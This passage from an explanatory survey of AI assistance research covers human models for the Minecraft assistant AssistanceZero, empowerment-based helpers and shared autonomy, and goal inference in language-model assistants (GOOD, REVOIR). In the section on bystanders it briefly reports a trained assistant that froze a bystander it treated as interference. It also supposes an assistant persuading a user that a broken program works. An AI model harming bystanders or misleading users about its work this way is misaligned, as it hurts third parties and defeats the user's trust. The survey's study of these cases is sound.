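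The newest results use no human games and no training partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a program that would cooperate with strangers in OvercookedV2, where one cook may not know the recipe. The models could test and revise the program only by running it with a copy of itself. In the three kitchens described earlier, the best of these programs raised the top score with strangers from 46 to 137 when a player could give up points to display the recipe, from 6 to 172 when correct deliveries gave feedback, and from 112 to 197 when the uninformed player could only watch. However, their partners were programs from separate runs of the same language model, which may share assumptions that people don't.

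### Eight simulated builders

For MBAG, Laidlaw and colleagues made eight human models and tested how closely each resembled real players. Their human data consisted of 18 episodes from five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In half the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan or talking to the builder.

The researchers trained two of the models without human data, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, to build as much of a visible plan as possible. The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality, which most theory of reward inference assumes. Three more models are clones, one trained on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes, and one on all 18. The last three models each combine one of the clones with a search.

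The researchers shuffled the block types during training to get a usable clone from so little data, so a stone house with a wooden roof could also appear as a wooden house with a stone roof. They also gave the clone a memory, although the formal game assumes the human responds only to the current state and the plan. Memory improved the clone's predictions. It can also let one network represent builders of different skill, because the earlier actions in an episode show how good the builder is.

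*Cross entropy* measures how well a model predicts what people do. For each recorded action hₜ, take the probability p that the model gave it, given what had happened up to then (xₜ), and average the negative logarithms:

−(1/n) Σₜ log p(hₜ | xₜ).

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every action correctly and with certainty would score 0. With natural logarithms, a score of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.15. This is respectable, because a person with several blocks left to place can reasonably start with any of them. Guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions would score 9.9.

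The table shows the share of the house each model completed by itself after various lengths of time, and its cross entropy for people building alone and with an assistant.

| Builder | 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | Cross entropy, alone | Cross entropy, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 12.23 | 12.24 |
| AlphaZero | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 6.85 | 6.52 |
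| Clone, solo data | 8% | 13% | 30% | 58% | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| Clone, assisted data | 10% | 18% | 40% | 71% | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Clone, all data | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| piKL, solo data | 25% | 40% | 66% | 82% | 2.18 | 2.37 |
| piKL, assisted data | 26% | 42% | 74% | 92% | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| piKL, all data | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% | 1.98 | 2.20 |
| Real people | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% | – | – |

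The PPO builder predicts people worse than uniform guessing because it concentrates on a few efficient actions and gives almost no probability to the other actions people usually take. In five minutes, both reward-maximizing builders nearly finish the house, while people get less than halfway. A noisier version of the PPO builder might have come closer, but speed isn't the only difference, since people also have habits that don't affect the reward.

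The clones predict individual actions best, but the clone trained on all the data has built only 41 percent of the house after ten minutes, half as much as people. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. A small mistake puts the clone in a situation that the 18 episodes it was trained on don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

### Adding search to imitation

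The models in the last group use *piKL*, a method that runs Monte Carlo tree search starting from a clone's predictions. The simulated builder has access to the plan, so the search can calculate the true reward of each action. The search selects actions by the same formula as AssistanceZero's, which adds a bonus to each action's average value. The bonus is larger for actions that are likely and have rarely been tried. In piKL, the clone provides the probabilities, and the constant c that scales the bonus is 30 instead of 1.

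To see what the larger constant does, suppose that a builder can either walk on or place a correct block. The clone gives walking a probability of 0.85 and placing the block 0.15. Their rescaled values are 0.2 and 1, and after 16 simulations the search has tried walking 12 times and placing the block 4 times. With c = 1, walking scores about 0.46 and placing the block 1.12, so the search continues with the better action. With c = 30, the scores are about 8.0 and 4.6, and it goes back to what a person would probably do. The value of an action still matters, but it has to outweigh a strong pull toward the clone. The resulting policy approximately maximizes

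expected reward − λ · (divergence from the clone),

where λ grows with c.

This gives the builder enough foresight to recover from the clone's mistakes without making it play like an expert. The piKL builder based on all the data completes 26, 44, 75 and 91 percent of the house at the four times in the table, compared with 25, 42, 80 and 95 percent for people. Its predictions are only slightly worse than the clone's.

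The researchers chose c partly to get this match, so the similar pace is not independent evidence that piKL captures how people build. With c = 10, the builder finished 39 percent in three minutes. With c = 50, it finished 21 percent and predicted people a little better. The average pace also doesn't show differences between players, and a sample of five people can barely represent them.

Another limitation is that the piKL search plans as if the other player will never do anything. A simulated builder therefore has no reason to teach the assistant by placing informative blocks, or to leave a wall for it to finish. Any such behaviour has to come from the clone, which may have learned it from the nine assisted episodes.

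### Swapping the builders

Laidlaw and colleagues next trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight builders and tested every assistant with every builder, for 100 episodes per pair. Most assistants saved the builder some work without reducing how much of the house got finished. The assistants trained with the piKL builders did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero builders did worst.

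This is the most direct evidence in MBAG that the choice of human model affects the assistant, because only the simulated person changed. It is weaker evidence about which model is best for real people. Six of the eight test builders were clones or used a clone, and all six drew on the same five players, so an assistant could do well with them by adapting to those players' habits. The researchers still needed one assistant for further experiments, and chose the one trained with the piKL builder based on all the data.

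### Assistants that imitate

They compared this assistant with two others whose training resembles that of common AI products. For the *pretrained assistant*, they had a clone build 10,000 houses, removed the plans from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. The assistant then performs the actions it expects from the builder, much as a code-completion tool suggests the next line. For the *fine-tuned assistant*, they trained the pretrained network further to copy the experienced player who had helped in the original recordings. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns to imitate answers written by people.

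| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (piKL builder alone) | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the piKL builder about 65 place and break actions, while the imitating assistants saved 4 or 5. These numbers can't be compared with the earlier results for PPO and AssistanceZero, which used a clone as the builder. The clone completed only 71 percent of the house alone, which left an assistant a good deal to add. The piKL builder completed 90 percent alone, and roughly nine tenths of what AssistanceZero built was work the builder would otherwise have done.

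The test favoured AssistanceZero, which had trained with the same piKL builder. The researchers had generated the pretraining data with a clone and tuned the fine-tuned assistant to work with a clone. They tried 540 combinations of settings, but that assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise for millions of steps in a simulator that supplied the true plan and reward. A trial with people removes the advantage of a familiar partner, but not the difference in training data.

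### Sixteen people building houses

In this trial, 16 people each built a house five times, first alone for practice. Each then built the same house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human, in an order that varied between participants. Comparing each person's builds with one another reduces the effect of differences in skill, and varying the order keeps practice from consistently favouring one assistant. The participants didn't know which assistant they had or whether the assistants differed. The houses were new to all the assistants, including the human expert, Micah Carroll, the first author of the Overcooked study.

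On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 (90 percent margin ±0.3), AssistanceZero at 3.1 (±0.4) and the expert at 4.0 (±0.5). AssistanceZero closed about 60 percent of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it in one place as nearly as helpful as the expert, but they also acknowledge a sizeable performance gap, which fits the ratings better.

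Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). With 16 people, this is reasonable evidence that the assistant saves work, but how much it saves is uncertain. Participants commented that the fine-tuned assistant was no help at all. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections like the one to the wall that was too high. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break several others. The fruit game lasted only ten steps, which left people little time to correct a mistaken assistant in this way.

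The task was still an easy one for learning what someone wants, because participants didn't design the house as they built it or change their minds partway through. The experimenters assigned each house and showed it to the participant as a transparent blueprint, and the participant had already built it at least once before an assistant joined. The trial therefore tests whether the assistant can infer a settled plan from a new person's actions, which is what its training prepared it for.

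Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* announces a public demonstration, based on the same setup, that retrains the assistant on recordings of a player's own games.

### The missing comparison with human feedback

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge an AI system's outputs and further training favours the outputs they prefer. Their experiments don't include an assistant trained with RLHF. The fine-tuned assistant corresponds only to the stage before RLHF.

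They give three reasons. The usual methods assume a single agent, while MBAG has two players. Language-model training usually compares conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message, and the equivalent in MBAG would be to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether moving left was more helpful than moving up. They also note that for language models, fine-tuning alone often comes close to the full procedure.

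These are good reasons not to copy the language-model procedure exactly, but they don't rule out the comparison. A fixed human model makes MBAG a single-agent problem, and AssistanceZero's own training relies on this. People also don't have to judge single actions. In the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, they compared short video clips, and in MBAG they could compare a minute of building by each of two assistants with the plan in view. Fine-tuning works well for language models that have already learned a great deal from human text. In MBAG it produced an assistant that built 3 percent of the house, so feedback could have improved it far more.

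The experiments show that practising with a realistic simulated builder and a correct reward works much better than copying nine episodes of expert help. This method has not been compared with training on people's judgments. A fair comparison would have to account for the cost of collecting those judgments. It would also have to account for AssistanceZero receiving the exact plan for every training house, because a designer could rarely supply such a plan for tasks outside a game.

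## Helping without inferring a reward: empowerment and shared control

AssistanceZero helps people by inferring the house they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, point out that this kind of inference fails when people don't behave as the agent's model of them predicts, or when the agent's list of candidate goals leaves out the real one. They propose that an assistant should instead increase the range of outcomes a person can bring about and let her choose among them. For example, if heavy objects block a hallway, the robot would clear a path rather than carry her to the destination it infers.

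In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) add that people's goals change and may not be identifiable from behaviour. Their assistant models how people would pursue each possible goal, but has no belief about which goal anyone has.

### Measuring influence in bits

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how far someone's actions can determine later states. Let A be a sequence of T actions starting in state s, and S the state that follows. Then

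E(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s).

I is *mutual information*, H is entropy, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. The first entropy is high when many different states could follow. Subtracting the second removes any variation that her actions don't explain, so chance events don't count as influence. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results.

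A person at her desk in a study can stay there, walk to the window, try the kitchen door or try the garden door. With both doors locked, trying either one leaves her at the desk, so there are two possible results and her empowerment over one action is 1 bit. If the assistant unlocks the kitchen door, there are three possible results and her empowerment rises to 1.58 bits. Unlocking both doors raises it to 2 bits, but if both led to the kitchen, unlocking the second would add nothing. If the garden door stayed locked and the kitchen door opened on only half her attempts, her empowerment would be 1.17 bits. The assistant can calculate these values without knowing where she wants to go.

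### Freeing a person surrounded by blocks

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know which cell the person wants to reach. It estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of person and blocks. They compared this assistant with others that kept a probability distribution over candidate goals. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and the average number of steps in successful trials.

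| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the goal | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the goal | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Goal inference was faster when the list of goals was short and correct, but unreliable otherwise. In the failed trials, the assistant moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited next to the block, and nothing changed until the trial timed out after 1,000 steps.

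This is weaker evidence against goal inference than it looks. When every cell was a candidate goal, the true goal was always included, so the failures came from how the assistant interpreted behaviour and acted on its guess. Someone who stops and stays beside a block is giving good evidence that she wants to get past it, and assistants in the fruit game learned to treat waiting as a signal. Goal inference can also work with a large number of possible goals, as it did for AssistanceZero with house plans.

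### Sharing one set of controls

In *shared autonomy*, a person and an agent operate the same machine. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a copilot for the Lunar Lander game in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Only the pilot can see the landing site. The copilot's Q-network receives the lander's state and the pilot's current command, and estimates the return of each of six actions, which combine steering left, right or neither with the main engine on or off.

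Always taking the best action would often override the pilot, who needs to see the effects of her commands in order to steer well. The copilot therefore considers only actions that satisfy

Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min),

and picks the one most similar to her command. At α = 0 it always takes the action it values most, and at α = 1 it always obeys.

Suppose the six values range from 0 to 10 and α = 0.6, so an action must be worth at least 4. The pilot steers left with the engine off, which is worth 3. The other engine-off actions are also worth less than 4, but steering left with the engine on is worth 10, so the copilot keeps her steering and fires the engine. With α = 0.8, the threshold would be 2 and the copilot would leave her command unchanged.

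This copilot does learn from a reward, which penalizes speed and tilt and includes a large bonus for landing at the right site or a large penalty for crashing. But it has no explicit belief about which site is right, so it has to learn what the pilot's commands imply about the site. The network had no memory because reacting only to the current command worked better in these tasks.

One simulated pilot flew well but often repeated its previous action. The copilot raised this pilot's success rate from 15 to 29 percent and cut its crash rate from 75 to 19 percent. The copilot alone succeeded 3 percent of the time. But when Reddy and colleagues supplied the set of possible landing sites and a roughly correct model of this pilot, Bayesian goal inference worked better than giving the network the raw commands.

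Twelve people then played an easier version of the game. Each landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. These teams also landed more often than the copilot by itself, though they crashed more often too.

In another trial, four people flew a real quadrotor. They had to land it on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, and the copilot knew where the pad was but not which object to face. People rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot's help. Here α was 1 whenever the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the person had full control while pressing a key and the copilot had full control the rest of the time. People typically turned the camera toward the object and then let the copilot land.

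### Adding empowerment to the copilot

Du and colleagues gave a similar copilot a bonus for empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow during play, so they simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions instead. They added 0.001 times this variance to the copilot's usual reward.

Variance is only a rough substitute for entropy. Four equally likely positions one unit apart have an entropy of 2 bits and a variance of 1.25, while two equally likely positions ten units apart have an entropy of 1 bit and a variance of 25. The pilot and copilot also control the same lander, so the bonus rewards keeping the lander easy to move, whether the pilot or the copilot is moving it.

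Twenty people played 50 games with each copilot. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the bonus and 17 percent without it, a highly significant difference. The copilot with the bonus flew more slowly and stably, though nobody had programmed it to stabilize the lander.

The evidence that people felt more in control is weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their control at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that they gained stability but lost some control over the side thrusters. Both copilots also received the usual reward for landing at the right site, so the study shows that empowerment can improve assistance trained on a task reward, but it does not show that empowerment can replace that reward.

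### Learning to estimate influence

Random simulations become less useful as the environment grows. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate influence with neural networks instead. They use *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions the person takes in practice rather than the most influence she could have:

E(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(hₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ].

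Here h is her action and s⁺ is a later state, drawn from a random number of steps ahead. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead s⁺ tends to be.

To estimate the information, three networks each produce a vector. One vector, φ, represents the current state and both players' actions. Another, φ′, leaves out the human's action, and ψ represents a later state. Training is *contrastive*: it increases the inner product of φ or φ′ with the state that really followed, and decreases it for states taken from other examples. Up to a constant, the assistant's reward is then

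r = (φ − φ′) · ψ ≈ log [ P(s⁺ | s, a, h) / P(s⁺ | s, a) ].

If the kitchen door is unlocked and the person steps toward it, her step might raise the probability that she is in the kitchen later from 0.25 to 0.75. If she ends up there, the assistant receives a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. If the door is locked, her step changes nothing and the reward is zero. An ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize this reward without estimating her goal.

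Myers and colleagues repeated the block experiment with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, their assistant learned more slowly than the *AvE* assistant but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, it did much better than *AvE*, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. They also tested their assistant in Overcooked, where its partner was a model trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average reward.

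| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Learning to increase the partner's influence clearly produced useful help, though no real people took part in the experiments. The comparison with reward inference is less informative, because that baseline was no better than random in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. The baseline recovered a reward with IQ-Learn and was not trained to act under uncertainty about several goals.

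### When does influence lead to reward?

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between influence and reward. For a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β / e) · J,

where J is the person's average reward over many possible reward functions and β is her Boltzmann rationality. More effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for J. The proof assumes that she could eventually reach every state and that, before anyone knows what she wants, no state is more likely to be desirable than another. The guarantee is for the average, so an assistant could satisfy it and still hinder someone with an unusual goal.

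Averaging over goals also matters because a choice carries no information if everyone makes the same one. If everyone in the study always went to the kitchen, effective empowerment for that step would be zero, however many doors were unlocked. If half of them instead wanted the garden and went there, it would be 1 bit. In the proof, an action predicts the distant future only because it reveals which reward the person is pursuing. The assistant does not have to infer her goal, but the guarantee depends on her behaviour revealing it.

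### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to code completion. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence when typing something predictable, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. They took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose total probability, according to a language model, stayed above a threshold.

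For example, suppose the next four tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. The running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.46. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen said they would rather use the trained assistant. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the other model, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the untrained model made 333, averaging 82.

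The study supports stopping when the next step is hard to predict. It provides less evidence about empowerment, because the method never measures how a choice affects the rest of the program. Predictable text leaves the programmer little influence, but so can unpredictable text, such as a variable name that is hard to guess but makes no difference to what the program does. Predicting what she will type next also relies on some implicit knowledge of what she is trying to write.

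### Goals that come and go

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach to shared autonomy that doesn't need a fixed list of goals. Its robot arm tracks several explicit goals and replaces them as the situation changes. Fu, Xu and colleagues argue that copilots like Reddy's can improve single actions but don't identify the task or plan its steps, and may struggle with tasks unlike those in training. Given an explicit goal such as "open the oven", the robot can use a language model to write code for the whole movement. Once the oven is open, putting food inside can become one of its goals.

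The method is a *particle filter*, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses, or particles. Each particle is a possible goal:

1. A language model proposes goals many times, based on the objects present and what the person has already done. The robot merges duplicates and gives more weight to goals that came up more often.
2. It stops collecting proposals when those that have appeared only once make up at most 5 percent of the total, and drops them.
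3. As the person moves the joystick, the robot multiplies each goal's weight by exp(β · (c + 1)) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here c measures how well her movement matches the robot's own movement for that goal, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
4. If one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, the robot contributes 10 percent of the motion. If her movement points away from what every goal would require, it leaves her in full control.

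Suppose β = 1, two goals start out equally likely, and her movement matches one perfectly (c = 1) and is at right angles to the other (c = 0). The matching goal's weight rises to 0.73 after one update and 0.88 after two, so the robot begins to help after the second.

Twelve people used the arm for household tasks. With the particle filter, they succeeded about as often and took about as long as with direct control, but spent less time operating the joystick. On unfamiliar tasks, the robot initially had no code to help with, so people did all the work. The robot then used recordings of their movements to write code for later attempts. By the third attempt every trial succeeded, compared with about 67 percent for a system that blended commands with a pretrained robot policy, even though people told that system their goal aloud. Eleven of the 12 people preferred the particle filter. The study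 did not include a copilot trained by reinforcement learning or an assistant that maximized empowerment.

### Influence over the wrong things

Giving a person more influence doesn't help her if it is over things she doesn't care about. Suppose the assistant can either unlock the kitchen and garden doors or give her a panel that sets four coloured lights on or off. The panel offers 16 results, or 4 bits, while the doors offer 2. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would choose the panel even if she only wanted to get lunch from the kitchen.

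Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this gap can be arbitrarily large. They also describe an interface that gives the wrong result for every goal. If someone swapped the kitchen and garden doors without telling her, her choice would determine where she went as completely as before. An observer who knew about the swap could still infer her goal, but she would always end up in the wrong place.

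Heitzig and Potham's alternative is to measure how well a person could achieve each goal she might have. Their formula is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she pursued it, reduced for delay. They suggest ζ = 2, which favours reliable options. Two goals she could certainly reach would count for 1 bit, and four that she could reach half the time would count for 0. The swapped doors would score badly, because she would reach neither place when she tried to.

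This brings back part of the original problem, because someone has to decide which goals to count. If every pattern of lights counts as a goal, the panel again looks valuable. The assistant also needs a model of how she would pursue each goal. The evidence for this measure is so far theoretical.

### People who are not being helped

Giving one person more influence can also leave someone else with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on 5-by-5 grids with walls and boxes. They trained assistants with PPO either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and shows how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

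| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference did more harm in every row, although the difference was significant only in the last two. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant using it had less reason to stop those movements. Neither assistant's objective gave any weight to the bystander. A user might care about the bystander, but the goal-inferring assistant could infer only where the user wanted to go.

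In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This assistant raised the bystander's influence in 52 percent of the layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, but significantly lowered the user's reward.

### What an assistant loses without a belief

People often want fewer options. If the woman in the study locks the kitchen door so she can work, her empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 1 bit, and an assistant that maximized it would unlock the door. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that inferred what the family wanted could support that decision, while one that only protected their options might work against it.

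Without a belief about the goal, an assistant also has trouble finishing a task. It can clear the ground for a house, but it has no basis for choosing a wall's material when only the owner knows the plan. Unlike AssistanceZero, it can't treat one broken block as evidence that the whole wall is too high. It has no reason to ask what the owner wants, because the answer wouldn't change what it is trying to maximize.

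An assistant can infer a person's goal and still limit the damage when the inference is wrong. Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment, because in their failed trials an assistant that switched to empowerment would have moved the block off the goal. Fu's robot returns control to the person when no candidate goal fits. Even when one fits, the robot's contribution is small enough for the person to override.

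## Hidden user goals in language-model assistants

AssistanceZero could represent its uncertainty about a house plan because every cell held one of ten known block types. Nobody can list everything people might ask a chatbot to do. Language models offer a way to work without such a list, because they can describe possible goals, assess which ones fit a conversation, and simulate the user.

### A conversation as an assistance game

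Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with a recipe for training a language model in an assistance game:

1. Each message is an action. The user and the assistant take turns until the user ends the conversation, and the state is everything they have written so far.
2. The reward parameters θ are a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. The assistant doesn't see it.
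3. A language model plays the user, with θ in its prompt. Further training on real chats could make it more realistic.
4. When the conversation ends, another language model reads θ and judges whether the assistant completed the task.

For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

The recipe should reward clarifying questions because the reward depends on how the whole conversation turns out. Training on human feedback usually favours single replies that people rate highly, and they may rate a question poorly because it leaves the task undone. Suppose a request fits two tasks equally well, completing the right one is worth 1, and each extra exchange multiplies the reward by 0.9. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, while asking and then doing the right task earns 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the incentive to be strongest when a task is too complex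 to describe in one or two messages, since the assistant would have nothing to ask if the simulated user could put all of θ into her first message.

Because the judge has access to θ, an assistant that convinced the user that a broken program worked would still get a low reward. If some of the tests were hidden from the user as well, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that she hadn't noticed.

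Laidlaw and colleagues outlined this recipe but did not train an assistant with it. Other projects have carried out parts of it. Two of them, GOOD and REVOIR, leave the language model unchanged and build goal tracking around it. Others train a model, but on narrower tasks than Laidlaw and colleagues envisaged.

### GOOD: a changing list of goals

The original assistance game has a single θ that comes from a known set and never changes. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that this doesn't fit conversation, because people often work out what they want as they talk. Someone may begin with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, say when asked that it can't contain dairy, and later name a brand. Their *open-universe assistance game* replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change at any point.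 The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

Exact inference over such sets is impossible in practice. The researchers' approximation, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses language models for each step:

1. After each round of dialogue, a model revises the candidate sets of goals and proposes new ones. These can include goals that the user has implied but not stated.
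2. A model compares pairs of sets and decides which fits the conversation better. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. In a tie, both get a win point if they are likely and a loss point if they are unlikely.
3. GOOD drops sets with too many losses, along with goals that the assistant has already achieved.
4. Another model receives the remaining sets, with the doubtful ones marked, and chooses whether to act or to continue the conversation.

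A set with W win points and L loss points gets the score

(W + 1) / (W + L + 2),

which is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. By default, GOOD treats a set as likely if its score is at least 0.85 and the distribution's variance is at most 0.02. Three straight wins are enough, with a score of 7/8. After a single loss, a set needs eight wins to qualify.

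The score is not a probability that the user has these goals. Scores don't add up to 1 across the candidate sets, and the variance tends to shrink as the model makes more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household tasks for a simulated robot, and Python programming, including five real software issues. GPT-4o-mini played users from written profiles, such as a marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake. The baselines acted on either the full conversation or a summary of it. Language models scored the results, and on small samples their scores for the assistant's choices correlated with human scores at 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot.

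In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat both baselines on the final task, but cost somewhat more per round. The comparison favours GOOD, because it had seven versions with different combinations of models, while each baseline had one. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but the scoring rules explicitly penalized systems that didn't show their goals.

A separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions shows that pairwise comparison helps only if the right goal is among the candidates. When the candidates included rewordings of the correct answer, pairwise comparison ranked one of these rewordings first every time, while asking a model directly succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates, pairwise comparison was right only 33 percent of the time, slightly below the 37 percent for a model that just answered the question.

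### REVOIR: whether a question is worth its cost

GOOD leaves the decision to ask a question to a language model's judgment. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, calculate it instead. Their *conversational assistance game* gives a reward for the final result and subtracts the cost to the user of reading questions, writing answers and correcting mistakes. Their method, REVOIR, compares the value of acting now with the value of asking first:

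V_act(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(θ) · G(a, θ) − C(a) ],

V_ask(b) = E[ V_act(b′) ] − C(question) − C(answer).

Here b is the belief over the user's possible intents θ, G is the reward for action a if the intent is θ, C is the penalty for asking, and b′ is the belief after the answer. REVOIR asks only if V_ask is higher. The *value of information* is how much the answer improves the expected reward, before subtracting C.

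Suppose a household assistant making an omelette assigns probability 0.7 to the user wanting ordinary milk and 0.3 to the user wanting non-dairy milk. The right milk is worth 1 and the wrong milk 0, so using ordinary milk without asking has an expected value of 0.7. A clear answer from the user would guarantee the right milk. The value of information is therefore 0.3, and a question with a total penalty of 0.1 is worth asking. The table varies the situation but keeps that penalty.

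| Situation | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| She answers clearly | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Her answer is right only 75 percent of the time | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| She can correct a mistake at a cost of 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| She can correct a mistake at a cost of 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

When a wrong guess is easy to correct, the assistant should guess what the user wants instead of asking, because the user then has to respond only if the guess is wrong. Asking is better when a correction takes a lot of work, such as cooking a second omelette.

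An assistant that chose questions only to reduce its uncertainty might instead ask whether she will eat at the table or the counter. If both were equally likely, the answer would provide one bit of information, compared with 0.88 bits for the milk question, but it wouldn't change how the assistant cooks.

REVOIR estimates these quantities with a language model. In the question-answering tests, the model generated five possible intents and scored how well each fitted the conversation. It also generated five questions and simulated the user's answer to each question under each intent, so each decision about whether to ask took 25 simulated answers. It then estimated how good its reply would be after receiving an answer.

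These tests used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, and REVOIR predicted the user's answers with a different model and different prompts, so it didn't have a perfect model of the user. The table shows results with the small model Llama-3.1-8B when the assistant's first answer was final. ReAct is a common method in which a model reasons in text before each action. The researchers penalized messages that exceeded a word budget, so a larger budget reduced the penalty for asking questions.

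| Method | Questions asked | Correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Maximize information, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, 20 samples per turn | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| ReAct, shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's main advantage here is that it asks fewer questions. With about two questions, it scored almost as well as ReAct did with nearly four. Among the methods that had to find out the intent, ReAct with 20 samples was the most accurate, but it used more computation. When users could correct an answer, only REVOIR reduced the combined number of questions and corrections, as the omelette example suggests it should. More reasoning did not have this effect on GPT-5.4-mini. At reasoning settings above "low", the model asked very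 few questions and apparently used the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

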